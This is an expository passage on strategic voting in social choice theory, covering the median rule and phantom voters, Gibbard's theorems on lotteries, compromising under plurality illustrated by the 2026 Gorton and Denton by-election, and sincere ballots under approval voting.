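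The economist Duncan Black introduced single-peaked preferences in 1948. According to *Strategy-proofness with single-peaked and single-dipped preferences* (2023), he was also the first to show that the median rule is strategyproof for them and selects the Condorcet winner. In the committee's case, the Condorcet winner is 20, because Jonas and Marta prefer it to anything lower, and Ines and Jonas prefer it to anything higher. With an even number of voters there may be two middle numbers, and Black let one person choose between them.

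### A voter with two peaks

Now suppose Marta thinks that 60 would pay for a proper conference, 10 for a video call, and 20 for a weekend in a bad hotel, so she ranks the budgets 60, 10, 20. If she honestly reports 60, she gets 20, her last choice. If she reports 0, the numbers are 0, 10 and 20, and she gets 10. Misreporting helps her here, but that depends on what the others report. Had Jonas reported 60, Marta would have got 60 by reporting honestly and only 10 by reporting 0.

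So the median rule is manipulable if voters may have any preference, as the theorem implies. *Comparing Generalized Median Voter Schemes According to their Manipulability* explains in game-theoretic terms how restricting preferences can prevent this: the restriction shrinks the game, and strategies that were not dominant in the larger game may be dominant in the smaller one.

Marta's odd preference may lead her to misreport and change the budget, but it doesn't give anyone else a reason to misreport. The argument that honesty is best for Ines depends only on her own preference and holds whatever numbers the others report, for whatever reason.

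On some questions, nearly everyone lacks the single-peaked preferences that make honesty best under the median rule. *Strategy-proofness with single-peaked and single-dipped preferences* contrasts schools and hospitals, which people tend to want nearby, with prisons. A resident likes a prison least at her own house and more the farther away it is in either direction. Suppose a resident at kilometre 52 of a 100-kilometre road wants the prison as far away as possible, which makes kilometre 0 her ideal site. If two other voters name kilometres 40 and 90, her honest vote puts the prison at 40, which is 12 kilometres from her house. If she named kilometre 100 instead, the prison would go at 90, which is 38 kilometres away.

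### Phantom voters

In 1980 the economist Hervé Moulin showed that the other strategyproof rules for single-peaked preferences are all variations on the median. Each rule combines some fixed numbers with the voters' reports and takes the median of them all. The fixed numbers, called *phantom voters*, act like ballots that never change.

Weymark states the theorem for n voters with single-peaked preferences and a rule whose possible outcomes form an interval. A rule that treats all voters alike is strategyproof if and only if it picks the median of the n ideal points and n + 1 fixed numbers, called phantoms. If the rule must also be *Pareto efficient*, meaning it never picks a number when everyone prefers another, it uses n − 1 phantoms instead.

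Honesty remains a voter's best strategy when phantoms are added, because they are more ballots that she can't change. The other voters' ballots and the phantoms together set an interval within which she can choose the outcome, and her honest report picks the point in it that she likes best. The harder half of the theorem is that no other rule makes honesty always best.

With three voters and a scale from 0 to 100, an efficient rule has two phantoms. Where the committee puts them makes a large difference:

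| Phantoms | All five numbers in order | Budget | What the rule amounts to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 100 | 0, 10, 20, 60, 100 | 20 | The ordinary median |
| 0 and 0 | 0, 0, 10, 20, 60 | 10 | The lowest ideal wins |
| 100 and 100 | 10, 20, 60, 100, 100 | 60 | The highest ideal wins |
| 30 and 30 | 10, 20, 30, 30, 60 | 30 | The budget stays at 30 unless all three want to move it the same way |
| 33 and 67 | 10, 20, 33, 60, 67 | 33 | A rough proportional compromise |

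If efficiency is not required, the committee can use four phantoms and put them all at 30. The budget is then 30 whatever anyone reports, so the rule is strategyproof but useless. Moulin also covered rules that favour some voters over others, including dictatorship. Defining such a rule takes one number for each possible group of voters, which is 2ⁿ numbers for n voters.

In *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness*, Jennings, Laraki and colleagues (2021) identify the evenly spaced phantoms in the last row as the only choice that makes the outcome proportional. Suppose 51 of 100 voters want to spend nothing on a project and 49 want to spend 100. The ordinary median is 0. With 99 phantoms at 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 99, honesty is still a dominant strategy for every voter, but the median is 49, so the minority's share of the budget equals its share of the votes.

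More rules are strategyproof if we assume more about voters' preferences. Suppose no venue costs between 20 and 40, so the committee takes the median and moves any number in that gap to the nearer end. A voter whose ideal is 28 faces reports of 10 and 60. Her honest report leads to a budget of 20, but if her preferences are only assumed to be single-peaked, she may prefer 40, which she could get by reporting 40. If she cares only about the distance from her ideal, she prefers 20 and has no reason to lie. *On Strategy-proofness and Symmetric Single-peakedness* (Massó and Moreno de Barreda, 2010) describes the full class of rules that are strategyproof for voters of this kind. The class includes Moulin's rules and versions of them with certain jumps, which help when some outcomes are not feasible.

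### Can the committee use a median to pick a city?

Black thought that the options in many practical questions fall along a natural line, as when candidates in an election can be ordered from left to right. The median rule then picks the middle voter's favourite.

The committee's original rankings of Athens, Berlin and Cairo happen to fit a line too, with Cairo in the middle, because nobody ranks Cairo last. The five favourites, in order along that line, are Athens, Cairo, Cairo, Berlin and Berlin, so the median is Cairo, which is also the Condorcet winner. Ines had to misreport her favourite to get Cairo under plurality, but under the median rule she gets it by naming Athens, her true favourite.

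But this is luck, because if Ines's second choice were Berlin, an honest vote for Athens would still produce Cairo, now her last choice, and she could get Berlin by naming it. The guarantee holds only if nobody ranks the middle city last, and nothing about these three cities makes that likely. The committee also can't wait for the ballots and then choose a line that fits them, because members could then influence the line through their votes.

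So the median rule is a good solution to a narrow class of problems. For a tax rate, an opening time or a budget, most people probably have one ideal and dislike departures from it, and the rule requires little else. For most choices among three or more cities or job applicants, it offers no way around Gibbard's theorem.

### Drawing one ballot from a hat

The random ballot doesn't require the options to be arranged along a line. Each member writes down a city, the chair draws one slip from a hat, and the meeting is held in the city on that slip. If all five members vote honestly, Athens has a one-in-five chance of being chosen, and Berlin and Cairo each have a two-in-five chance.

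If the chair draws someone else's slip, Ines's makes no difference. If the chair draws hers, the meeting goes to the city she wrote down, so she should write down her favourite. Naming Cairo, which helped her under plurality, would move a fifth of the probability from Athens to a city she likes less. This is true whatever the other four do. Her attitude to risk doesn't matter either, because whichever slip is drawn, she would have no reason to regret an honest one.

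The 1973 theorem does not apply to this procedure because the slips determine only each city's chance of winning, and a random draw from the hat then picks the winner. One person's slip decides the result, but nobody knows in advance whose it will be.

The random ballot can override a majority. If 51 people want to meet in Berlin and 49 want to meet in Cairo, it chooses Cairo 49% of the time. Majority rule, which is also strategyproof with two options, would always choose Berlin.

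How bad this is depends on the measure. If we count the people who get the city they want, majority rule satisfies 51 and the random ballot only slightly fewer, 50.02 on average. The gap grows as opinion becomes less evenly divided, until the split reaches 75 to 25, where majority rule satisfies 75 people in a hundred and the random ballot 62.5 on average. *Rolling the Dice* (Brandt 2017), a survey of voting with lotteries, gives the example of two voters against one, where the average chance of getting one's way is 2/3 under majority rule and 5/9 under the random ballot. Even when 99 people in a hundred agree, the random ballot has a one per cent chance of choosing what the other person wants.

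### Gibbard's theorem for lotteries

In his 1977 paper, Gibbard asked whether some other mixture of voting and chance does better. One might hope, for instance, to pick a few good candidates and use a lottery only to choose among them.

Gibbard considered *decision schemes*, which take strict rankings from the voters and assign each candidate a probability of winning. Whether a misreport helps a voter depends on how she compares the resulting lotteries. He assumed that a voter gives each candidate a number, called a *utility*, and values a lottery by its *expected utility*, the average of those numbers weighted by the candidates' chances of winning. A scheme is strategyproof if a misreport never raises a voter's expected utility, for any utilities that fit her true ranking. Brandt considers this a rather strong requirement, since a scheme can fail it because of contrived and very unlikely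 utilities.

Gibbard's own examples include a different lottery, in which members hand in rankings, the chair draws two cities from a hat, and a majority of the ballots decides between them. A voter's order of Berlin and Cairo matters only if the chair draws those two, and then a false order can only hurt her. With the committee's original rankings, Cairo beats either rival and Berlin beats Athens, so Cairo has a two-in-three chance of winning and Berlin has a one-in-three chance. Ines can safely put Athens first, and her ballot still helps Cairo against Berlin. The drawback is that a city everyone ranks first loses whenever the chair doesn't draw it.

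In the theorem, a scheme is *unilateral* if only one voter's ballot can affect the probabilities, and *duple* if only two fixed candidates can ever win.

**Gibbard's theorem of 1977.** Every strategyproof decision scheme is a lottery over schemes that are each unilateral or duple.

In symbols, if d(x, P) is the probability that x wins when the profile is P, then

d(x, P) = a₁d₁(x, P) + … + aₘdₘ(x, P),

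where the weights a₁, …, aₘ are positive and add up to 1, and each dⱼ is unilateral or duple. The random ballot is a lottery over five unilateral schemes, one per member. Drawing two cities is a lottery over three duple schemes, one per pair. Gibbard remarks that one could also toss a coin to choose between these two methods. His theorem implies that every strategyproof scheme is built in much the same way.

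The proof starts with the smallest possible change to a ballot, a swap of two cities next to each other in the ranking. If such a swap raised the total probability of the cities ranked above the pair, a voter who valued those cities highly and the rest hardly at all would gain by making it. If the swap lowered that total, a voter with the swapped ranking and similar values would gain by swapping back. The total therefore can't change, and the same reasoning at every other point in the ranking shows that no city outside the pair gains or loses probability. A swap can only move probability within the pair, towards the city that rises.

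Gibbard then proves that the amount it moves is the sum of two parts. The first depends only on the ranking of the voter who makes the swap, and Gibbard builds the unilateral schemes from parts of this kind. The second depends only on how each voter orders the two swapped cities, and he builds the duple schemes from these parts.

### Only dictators are left

The theorem still allows some peculiar schemes. Gibbard cites a proposal by the economist Richard Zeckhauser to give each voter several ballots for her first choice, fewer for her second and fewer again for her third, and then draw one ballot at random. If the numbers are three, two and one, honesty is a dominant strategy, but a city that all five members rank last still has a one-in-six chance of winning.

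A natural remedy is to require Pareto efficiency, which would give that city no chance. Gibbard shows that with three or more candidates, the only strategyproof schemes that meet this requirement are lotteries over dictators, and he credits the result to Hugo Sonnenschein. A duple scheme fails the requirement when everyone ranks a third city above both cities in its pair, because it must still pick one of the two. A unilateral scheme depends on only one voter's ballot. Since every other voter might share her ranking, the scheme must give no chance to any city she ranks below another, so only her favourite can win.

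Voters need not have equal chances of being the dictator. But if the scheme must treat all voters alike, their chances must be equal, and the random ballot is the only scheme left.

The earlier theorem about voting without chance also follows. If every probability is 0 or 1, all the schemes in the mixture must agree, so the rule is itself unilateral or duple. It therefore has a dictator or at most two possible winners.

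When ballots allow ties, a strategyproof scheme need not be a lottery over unilateral and duple schemes. The dictator with a "prime henchman" is one exception. Gibbard argues that this matters little, because any strategyproof scheme must still coincide with such a lottery whenever nobody reports a tie.

Gibbard calls any mixture of unilateral and duple schemes "grossly defective" as a way of making community decisions, but Brandt finds the 1977 theorem much more positive than the 1973 one. His reasons are that a random dictatorship with equal chances is fair in a way that an ordinary dictatorship isn't, and that it gives minorities some chance of getting their way. He adds that people use it to assign objects fairly, usually by having participants choose one after another in a random order.

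Both have a point, and the stakes and the number of decisions probably matter more than the mathematics. Few people would let one randomly drawn ballot choose a government. But Brandt also notes that probabilities can stand for shares of time or money. A committee that meets every year could avoid letting a single draw decide everything by meeting in Athens one year in five and in Berlin and Cairo two years each.

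### The compromise that never wins

Another defect of the random ballot is that a candidate who is nobody's favourite can never win, whichever ballot is drawn. Dutta, Peters and Sen (2005), in *Strategy-proof Cardinal Decision Schemes*, imagine 1,000 voters and 1,001 candidates. Each voter has a different favourite, and all of them have the same second choice, who therefore cannot win.

Suppose 1,000 voters each have a different favourite but share the same second choice. Each gives her favourite a utility of 1, the second choice 0.9 and everyone else 0. The random ballot gives each voter an expected utility of 0.001, while electing the second choice would give each 0.9, so every voter would prefer the second choice before the draw. Gibbard proved that with three or more candidates, a strategyproof scheme can avoid all such cases only if it has a dictator.

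Gibbard (1978), in *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes*, extended his theorem to every procedure that gives each person finitely many actions and assigns a lottery to each combination of them. This includes procedures whose ballots can record that a voter's second choice is nearly as good as the first, which ranked ballots can't do. If everyone has a dominant action whatever their utilities, the procedure again amounts to a lottery over unilateral and duple procedures, provided people use suitable dominant actions.

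In an unpublished 1980 paper, the Norwegian scholar Aanund Hylland removed the restriction to finitely many actions, so that voters may report their exact utilities. Even so, if honesty is dominant, there are at least three candidates, and a unanimous favourite is certain to win, the procedure is a lottery over dictators. Dutta and colleagues offered a simpler proof, but Dutta, Peters and Sen (2008) conceded in an erratum that one step was wrong and that they could repair it only with an extra assumption. The theorem itself rests on Hylland's work, and the erratum mentions another proof by Shasikanta Nandeibam.

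The other way to help the compromise is to drop the requirement that voters have dominant strategies. In *Robust Mechanism Design and Dominant Strategy Voting Rules*, Börgers and Smith (2011) study two voters who act on their beliefs about each other. Unless one voter is certain to be the dictator, there is a procedure that both voters expect to be at least as good for them as random dictatorship, whatever they believe, and sometimes better. But those expectations can be wrong. When Börgers and Smith judge results by the voters' actual preferences instead, no procedure reliably improves on random dictatorship, even in the sum of the two voters' utilities. These procedures also require each voter to think about what the other will do, which the random ballot does not.

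### Infinitely many voters

The theorem also fails if the electorate is infinite. The proof of Arrow's theorem splits a decisive group repeatedly until one person is left, but with infinitely many voters the splitting need never end. A rule that no single voter can manipulate is then easy to construct: go through the cities in alphabetical order and choose the first one that infinitely many people name. No one ballot can change the result. In *Infinite Voters and the Possibility of a Cheatproof Social Choice Function*, Pazner and Wesley (1974) proved the stronger claim that some rule without a dictator resists manipulation by groups as well. According to Mihara (2000), in *Existence of a Coalitionally Strategyproof Social Choice Function*, their proof shows that such a rule exists but does not construct one. Mihara constructs an explicit example by admitting only profiles in which the supporters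 of each candidate form a group that one can describe. The drawback is that an infinite group can decide the outcome alone even if it makes up an arbitrarily small part of the electorate. Mihara also suggests interpreting an infinite electorate as finitely many people, each counted once for every possible state of the world. If each person's preferences are the same in every state, his rule has a dictator.

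## Plurality voting: deserting a favourite who cannot win

Ines could keep the meeting out of Berlin by naming Cairo instead of Athens, her favourite. This strategy is called *compromising*, which means raising an acceptable candidate above one's favourite to stop someone worse from winning. In *Strategic Voting and Nomination*, Green-Armytage (2013) simulated elections under eight voting rules and found plurality the most vulnerable to compromising.

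### One ballot, three effects

The committee has grown to ten members and moved its office to Cairo. Ties still go to the city nearest the office, so Cairo wins any tie it is part of, and Athens wins a tie with Berlin. Ines now prefers Athens to Berlin and Berlin to Cairo. Here are three ways the other nine might vote:

| The other nine ballots | Ines names Athens | Ines names Berlin | Effect of switching to Berlin |
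|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Athens, 4 Berlin, 4 Cairo | Cairo | Berlin | She gets her second choice instead of her last |
| 1 Athens, 5 Berlin, 3 Cairo | Berlin | Berlin | None |
| 4 Athens, 1 Berlin, 4 Cairo | Athens | Cairo | She gets her last choice instead of her first |

The same insincere ballot can help her, make no difference, or deprive her of the best result she could have had. Voting for Cairo never helps her. If it changed the result, it would either elect Cairo, her last choice, or stop Athens from winning.

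It is easy to work out exactly when switching to Berlin pays. Let a, b and c be the numbers of other members who name Athens, Berlin and Cairo. Ines gains only if Cairo wins when she is honest and Berlin wins when she switches. For Cairo to win against her honest ballot, c must be at least a + 1 and at least b. For Berlin to win after the switch, b + 1 must be more than c. Ines therefore has a profitable misreport exactly when

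b = c and a < c.

Berlin and Cairo must be tied without her vote, and Athens must be behind them. With other candidates and tie-breaking rules, the numbers change by one vote, but the principle is the same.

The other nine members' ballots can split among the three cities in 55 ways. Switching to Berlin helps Ines in only one of them, the split in the top row. It hurts her in five and makes no difference in the other 49. These counts are a weak argument for honesty because the splits are not equally likely. In all five harmful cases, at least three of the other members name Athens. If Ines is confident that Athens has almost no support, she can rule those cases out.

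### Voting without seeing the other ballots

Ines usually won't know a, b and c, so she has to weigh the cases in which switching would help against those in which it would hurt. The standard way to do this comes from *A Theory of Voting Equilibria* (Myerson and Weber, 1993).

Suppose she gives Athens a utility of 10, Berlin 6 and Cairo 0. In the version of the model in Kawai and Watanabe's *Inferring Strategic Voting* (2010), a coin toss settles ties. A ballot for Berlin can then affect the contest with Cairo either by breaking a tie or by creating one when Berlin is one ballot behind. In both cases it shifts a probability of one half from Cairo to Berlin, which is worth half the difference between their utilities.

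Write p(BC) for the chance that Berlin and Cairo are close enough at the top for one ballot to matter in this way, and likewise for the other pairs. Three-way ties are rare enough to ignore. Compared with staying at home, Ines can expect to gain

- ½ [p(AB) × (10 − 6) + p(AC) × (10 − 0)] by naming Athens
- ½ [p(AB) × (6 − 10) + p(BC) × (6 − 0)] by naming Berlin.

The first term for Berlin is negative because her ballot might defeat Athens.

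Suppose the chance of a decisive race is 0.1% between Athens and Berlin, 0.2% between Athens and Cairo, and 1% between Berlin and Cairo. Voting for Athens is then worth 0.012 and voting for Berlin 0.028, so she should switch to Berlin. If the chance of a decisive race between Athens and Cairo were also 1%, voting for Athens would be worth 0.052, and she should vote for Athens.

In general, with u for utility, she should desert Athens for Berlin if

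p(BC) × (u(B) − u(C)) > p(AC) × (u(A) − u(C)) + 2 × p(AB) × (u(A) − u(B)).

The 2 is there because switching both takes a ballot from Athens and gives one to Berlin, so it counts double in a race between them. When Cairo is the clear front-runner, Athens and Berlin are unlikely to tie for first place, and the last term hardly matters. The decision then depends on how much she likes her second choice and on how much likelier Berlin is than Athens to be level with Cairo:

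| Utility of Berlin (Athens 10, Cairo 0) | Ines should switch if a Berlin–Cairo tie is more likely than an Athens–Cairo tie by a factor of |
|---|---|
| 9 | 1.1 |
| 6 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 2 |
| 2 | 5 |
| 1 | 10 |

The factor is always above 1, so she should never desert a favourite who is at least as likely as her second choice to be level with the front-runner. She also should not switch if she knows nothing about the other voters. As Weber notes in *Approval Voting*, she can then treat all the close races as equally likely, so her best plurality vote is for her favourite.

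Weber also points out that the calculation assumes voters care only about who wins. Someone who wants a small party to get a respectable total, perhaps so that people take it more seriously next time, has a reason to stay loyal that these formulas leave out.

### Tiny chances, useful ratios

In a parliamentary election, the chance of casting a decisive ballot is tiny. If 37,000 people choose between two candidates and each is equally likely to pick either one, the chance of an exact tie is about 1 in 240. If each instead has a 51% chance of picking the leader, it falls to about 1 in 400,000, because even a small percentage lead among that many voters amounts to hundreds of votes.

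Given these numbers, a voter may well decide that voting isn't worth the effort, but they don't affect which ballot she should cast if she does vote. Dividing all three chances by a million makes both sides of the inequality a million times smaller, so the larger side stays larger. Her choice of ballot matters only in the cases where it can change the winner, so she needs to know how likely those cases are relative to each other.

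A rough poll may be enough for that. Suppose it puts Cairo at 40%, Berlin at 35% and Athens at 25%, and that its error in the gap between any two cities follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of five points. Berlin is then more than 50 times as likely as Athens to tie with Cairo for first place. That ratio is much larger than any factor in the table, so even an Athens supporter who thinks Berlin only slightly better than Cairo should switch to Berlin.

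Under plurality, a voter mostly needs to know which two candidates are in front, which is much less than knowing all the other ballots. Formal models of partial information lie between these extremes. But when the race for second place is close, nobody may know which two candidates are in front.

### Expectations that confirm themselves

Voters' beliefs about who can win also affect who wins. In New York's 1970 US Senate race, a Democrat and a liberal Republican split the liberal vote, and the Conservative candidate won with 39%.

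His model with Myerson includes a stylised version of that race, in which two liberals face a conservative. Thirty per cent of voters value the first liberal at 10, the second at 9 and the conservative at 0. Another 30% reverse the values for the two liberals. The remaining 40% want only the conservative.

Myerson and Weber look for a *voting equilibrium*, a situation in which all voters cast their best ballot given their beliefs about the likely close races, and the resulting totals bear those beliefs out. Under plurality there are three:

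| What liberal voters believe | How they vote | Totals (first liberal, second liberal, conservative) | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the first liberal can beat the conservative | All for the first liberal | 60, 0, 40 | First liberal |
| Only the second liberal can | All for the second liberal | 0, 60, 40 | Second liberal |
| Both have the same chance | Each for her favourite | 30, 30, 40 | Conservative |

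Voters have the same preferences in every row. In the top row, a liberal voter who prefers the second liberal has good reason to desert him because everyone else has deserted him. In the bottom row, everyone votes honestly, and 60% of the electorate gets its last choice.

The bottom row is fragile, however. By the rule for deserting a favourite, these voters switch as soon as one liberal is more than 10/9 times as likely as the other to tie with the conservative. A poll showing either liberal slightly ahead could easily create that difference.

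The model's predictions are too clear-cut to fit real elections well. Kawai and Watanabe point out that in its three-candidate equilibria, either the third-placed candidate gets no votes or the second and third candidates tie. In practice, third parties usually get some votes, but fewer than the second-placed party. In Myatt's (2007) model, voters have less precise information and coordinate only partly, so the trailing challenger loses some supporters but not all. Myatt finds this more consistent with actual results.

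### Gorton and Denton, February 2026

A by-election in Manchester shows how hard it can be to tell which two candidates are in front. Labour had won the Gorton and Denton seat in 2024 with about half the vote. By early 2026 Reform UK, the right-wing party led by Nigel Farage, looked able to win it, and voters who wanted to prevent that had to choose between Labour and the Greens.

The early evidence favoured Labour. A poll at the end of January, which Surmon (2026) reported in *Gorton and Denton by-election poll*, had Reform on 36%, Labour on 33% and the Greens on 21%. Surmon warned that it had only 143 respondents. The next day the University of Manchester's *Gorton and Denton by-election* (2026) suggested that Reform could benefit from a split vote on the left.

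In February an Omnisis poll reversed the order of the challengers, with the Greens on 33%, Reform on 29% and Labour on 26%. This poll wasn't much firmer, since its original 452 respondents shrank to 265 after weighting and the removal of people who were undecided or wouldn't vote, according to the newsletter The Week in Polls. The Independent's *Could Labour lose Gorton and Denton?* noted that most projections from national data still had Reform ahead of Labour. Even so, The London Economic (2026) reported five days before the vote that two well-known tactical-voting sites were now advising left-leaning voters to back the Greens.

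The polling firm Opinium carried out a final poll for the news outlet Byline Times and Forward Democracy, a group that encourages tactical voting. The poll came out two days before the election and put the Greens and Labour at 28% each and Reform at 27%, with the Greens two points ahead among the likeliest voters (Byline Times, 2026). Opinium's *Gorton and Denton constituency poll* described the race as too close to call. Labour used the poll for a bar chart that put it one point from Reform and left out the Greens. The fact-checker Full Fact said in *Labour by-election bar chart fails to show poll put them level with the Greens* that this risked misleading voters about who Reform's closest challenger was.

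UK Parliament's *By-election for the constituency of Gorton and Denton on 26 February 2026* (2026) lists 14,980 votes for the Greens, 10,578 for Reform and 9,364 for Labour. The Greens' majority was 4,402, so no single voter could have changed the result or gained by misreporting their preferences.

For groups of voters the picture is more interesting. The Greens and Labour had 24,344 votes between them. However those votes had been split, one of the two parties would have had at least 12,172, which is more than Reform got. If the same people had voted and none of them had moved to Reform or a smaller party, the split that so many people feared could not have let Reform in. The polls had left this open:

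| | Green | Labour | Reform | Half of the Green and Labour total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late January | 21% | 33% | 36% | 27% |
| Mid-February | 33% | 26% | 29% | 29.5% |
| Two days before | 28% | 28% | 27% | 28% |
| Result | 40.7% | 25.4% | 28.7% | 33% |

Reform could win through a split only if its share was higher than the figure in the last column. In January it was much higher. In the two later polls it was lower, but by much less than the margin of error, so voters who compromised had reason to fear a Reform win, even though the fear turned out to be groundless.

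Some of them may have kept their own favourite from winning. If at least 2,809 of the Green ballots came from people who preferred Labour, those people could have elected Labour by voting honestly together. Nobody knows whether there were that many. Labour's own review found that the two main reasons its former supporters gave for switching to the Greens were keeping Reform out and protest. But the rise in the Green vote is a poor measure of desertion. In *The figures that make Sagal Abdi-Wali's victory remarkable*, Kellner (2026) points out that the Workers Party, which had won 10.3% in 2024, did not stand this time. Some of its voters probably went to the Greens, and other voters may have changed their minds about which party they liked best.

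### How many voters desert their favourite?

A ballot doesn't record why someone cast it, so researchers have traditionally compared people's votes with the preferences they give in surveys. Kawai and Watanabe report that this method yields estimates of 3% to 17% of voters, but argue that these estimates measure the wrong thing. They define a *strategic voter* as someone who decides by considering the cases in which her ballot would be decisive. If her favourite is one of the two front-runners, she will normally vote for that candidate, so her ballot will look the same as an honest one. The survey method therefore counts only strategic voters who have a reason to desert their favourite.

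To estimate the larger group, Kawai and Watanabe used results from Japan's 2005 general election in 175 single-seat districts with three or four candidates each. The average district contained nine municipalities with separate vote counts. Their method compares similar places in different districts. For example, two left-leaning towns might be in different districts, one left-leaning and one conservative, each with a left-wing, a centrist and a conservative candidate. If everyone votes honestly, the towns should vote alike. If many people vote strategically, the town in the conservative district should give more votes to the centrist, because the left-wing candidate there has little chance of winning. Kawai and Watanabe used the size of such differences to estimate how many voters are strategic.

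In the published version, Kawai and Watanabe (2013) estimate that between 63.4% and 84.9% of voters were strategic, but that only 1.4% to 4.2% voted for someone other than their favourite. They give ranges because nobody can observe what voters believed about the likely close races, and different beliefs fit the same results.

The gap between the two estimates is understandable, because few voters in these districts had a hopeless favourite to desert. Most of the districts were contests between the two largest parties, with a Communist candidate far behind, and the Communists averaged under 8% where they stood. The 2010 draft put desertion slightly higher, at 2.4% to 5.5% of all voters. If all those deserters had been Communist supporters, the party would have lost roughly a quarter to two-fifths of its natural vote, which is a large share of the people with a reason to desert but well short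 of all of them.

A small number of voters deserting their favourite can also decide many seats. The draft estimated that if everyone in the 175 districts had voted honestly, one party would have won 17 to 40 more seats and another 20 to 45 fewer, because many races were close.

The estimate of desertion is probably the safer of the two, since it agrees with the survey research. The estimate of strategic voters depends more on the model, which infers voters' preferences from their age, income and education and assumes that everyone in a district has the same beliefs about the race. Kawai and Watanabe cite support for the general idea from small laboratory elections run by Robert Forsythe, Myerson, Weber and Thomas Rietz, in which people voted strategically under plurality and did so more often when they could see polls or past results.

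More recent work suggests that the pattern varies between countries. 慶 (2024) compared Japan's 2017 election with South Korea's 2016 election and found more strategic voting in Japan. Strategic voters in South Korea tended to move to major parties, as the theory predicts, while those in Japan moved in no consistent direction.

### Is it a fault?

The American political scientist William Riker thought that strategic voting makes election results arbitrary, so no one should read a popular will into them. *In Praise of Manipulation* (Dowding and van Hees, 2006) summarises his reasoning: every reasonable voting rule is manipulable, so even when a community has agreed on a rule, nobody can be sure that a particular result reflects the will of the people rather than manipulation.

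He was right that totals are hard to interpret. The 14,980 Green ballots in Gorton and Denton came partly from people who wanted a Green MP and partly from people who wanted anyone but Reform, and the count does not separate them. But "arbitrary" is too strong. Even under a manipulable rule, the result may reflect preferences quite well if few people deserted their favourite. A strategic ballot also carries some information, because a voter who understands plurality has no reason to vote for her last choice.

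Honest ballots can be just as misleading about what voters want. In Myerson and Weber's example, honest voting elects the conservative, whom 60% of voters like least. Strategic voting can prevent this, so compromising sometimes makes the result reflect voters' preferences better.

Others object to strategic voting because it seems dishonest. Dowding and van Hees reply with the US presidential election of 2000, in which some supporters of the Green candidate, Ralph Nader, voted for the Democrat Al Gore to keep out the Republican George W. Bush. Given that Nader couldn't win, these voters wanted Gore to win and voted for that outcome. Dowding and van Hees compare them to a shopper who isn't lying about what she likes when she buys beer because she can't afford champagne.

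They call this "sincere manipulation", although the ballot does not name the voter's favourite, and contrast it with voting for one candidate in order to elect another. As an example of the latter, suppose a committee of four will keep its meeting in Athens unless one other city gets more votes than any rival. Two members vote for Cairo and one votes for Berlin. Jonas, the fourth, prefers Athens to Berlin and Berlin to Cairo. An honest vote for Athens would send the meeting to Cairo, but if he votes for Berlin, Berlin and Cairo tie and the meeting stays in Athens.

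Dowding and van Hees prove that a rule never requires this sort of trick if it has what they call *top-monotonicity*, meaning that the current winner still wins when some voters move it to the top of their ballots. Plurality has this property because such a change can only raise the winner's total and lower the others'. So whenever a voter or a group can manipulate a plurality election, they can do it by openly voting for the candidate they are trying to elect.

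This seems a good answer to the charge of lying, since voters who mark a plurality ballot are choosing a candidate, not stating who their favourite is. But the answer doesn't address Riker's worry, which was about what observers can learn from the result and not about the voter's morals.

Satterthwaite had raised more practical objections in his doctoral thesis. He argued that strategic voting favours people who understand the system, wastes effort on finding out what others will do, gives voters a reason to conceal their preferences, obscures the records of politicians who vote in assemblies, and makes results depend on guesswork. Dowding and van Hees reply that most of these problems come from unequal information. They regard it as good for democracy that the possibility of manipulation gives citizens a reason to learn how their voting system works and what their neighbours want. They also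 note that concealment can happen even with only two candidates. Supporters of the trailing candidate can pretend that the leader is certain to win, hoping that some of the leader's voters will stay at home.

Their reply is strongest for a committee, whose members can learn from talking to each other. It is weaker for a constituency with tens of thousands of voters. Myerson and Weber distinguish campaigning that aims to change voters' preferences from campaigning that aims only to change their beliefs about who can win. Compromising makes the second kind worthwhile. People in Gorton and Denton did have a reason to inform themselves, but they needed to know which of two parties was a few points ahead. The polls couldn't settle that, and the parties had every reason to mislead them about it. Time spent studying bar charts also left less time to learn what the candidates would do in office.

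Dowding and van Hees accept that manipulation may sometimes be very harmful, and that one can criticise particular cases without condemning the practice. On the evidence here, the voter who compromises should not be blamed, because plurality lets her name only one candidate, so she can't support her favourite and also help to stop the candidate she fears.

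## Approval voting: strategy without a false ranking

Under approval voting, each voter marks as many candidates as she likes, and the candidate with the most marks wins. A voter who likes Athens best and Cairo least can help to defeat Cairo by approving Berlin as well as Athens, without withdrawing support from her favourite. The American Mathematical Society is one of the professional bodies that use the system, according to *Sincerity and Manipulation under Approval Voting* (Endriss, 2013).

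The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't apply directly to approval voting, because an approval ballot isn't a ranking. Four candidates can be ranked in 24 ways, but there are only 16 approval ballots, so a ballot can't record a full ranking. The theorem also assumes that each ranking has exactly one sincere ballot, as Endriss notes in *Vote Manipulation in the Presence of Multiple Sincere Ballots*.

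Gibbard's theorem requires neither assumption. It covers any game form, meaning any procedure that turns people's actions into an outcome, and this includes marking names on a ballot. Approval voting with a fixed tie-breaking rule involves no chance, so when there are three or more candidates, some voter must lack a dominant ballot.

### No ballot is always best

Ines, Jonas and Lucy are choosing a city, and ties go to the city that comes first in the alphabet. Ines prefers Athens to Berlin and Berlin to Cairo. Here is what each of her ballots achieves in two situations:

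| Ines approves | Jonas approves Berlin, Lucy approves Athens and Berlin | Jonas approves Cairo, Lucy approves Berlin and Cairo |
|---|---|---|
| Athens | Athens | Cairo |
| Athens and Berlin | Berlin | Berlin |
| Athens and Cairo | Athens | Cairo |
| Berlin | Berlin | Berlin |
| Anything else, or nothing | Berlin | Cairo |

When Jonas and Lucy both approve Berlin, Ines can get Athens only by leaving Berlin off her ballot. When they both approve Cairo, she can stop Cairo only by approving Berlin. No ballot can both omit and approve Berlin, so she has no dominant strategy.

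An approval ballot is sincere if the voter prefers every candidate she approves to every candidate she leaves out. For Ines, "Athens" and "Athens and Berlin" are both sincere, and in each situation at least one of them gets her the best available result. She has to guess how her colleagues will vote to choose between them, but she never has to misreport her preferences.

In every approval election with three candidates, a voter can safely approve her favourite, because the extra mark either changes nothing or makes the favourite win. For the same reason, she never gains by approving her last choice. Her only decision is whether to approve the middle candidate, and she is sincere either way. Gibbard's theorem implies that her best ballot depends on the other ballots, but not that she can ever gain by voting dishonestly.

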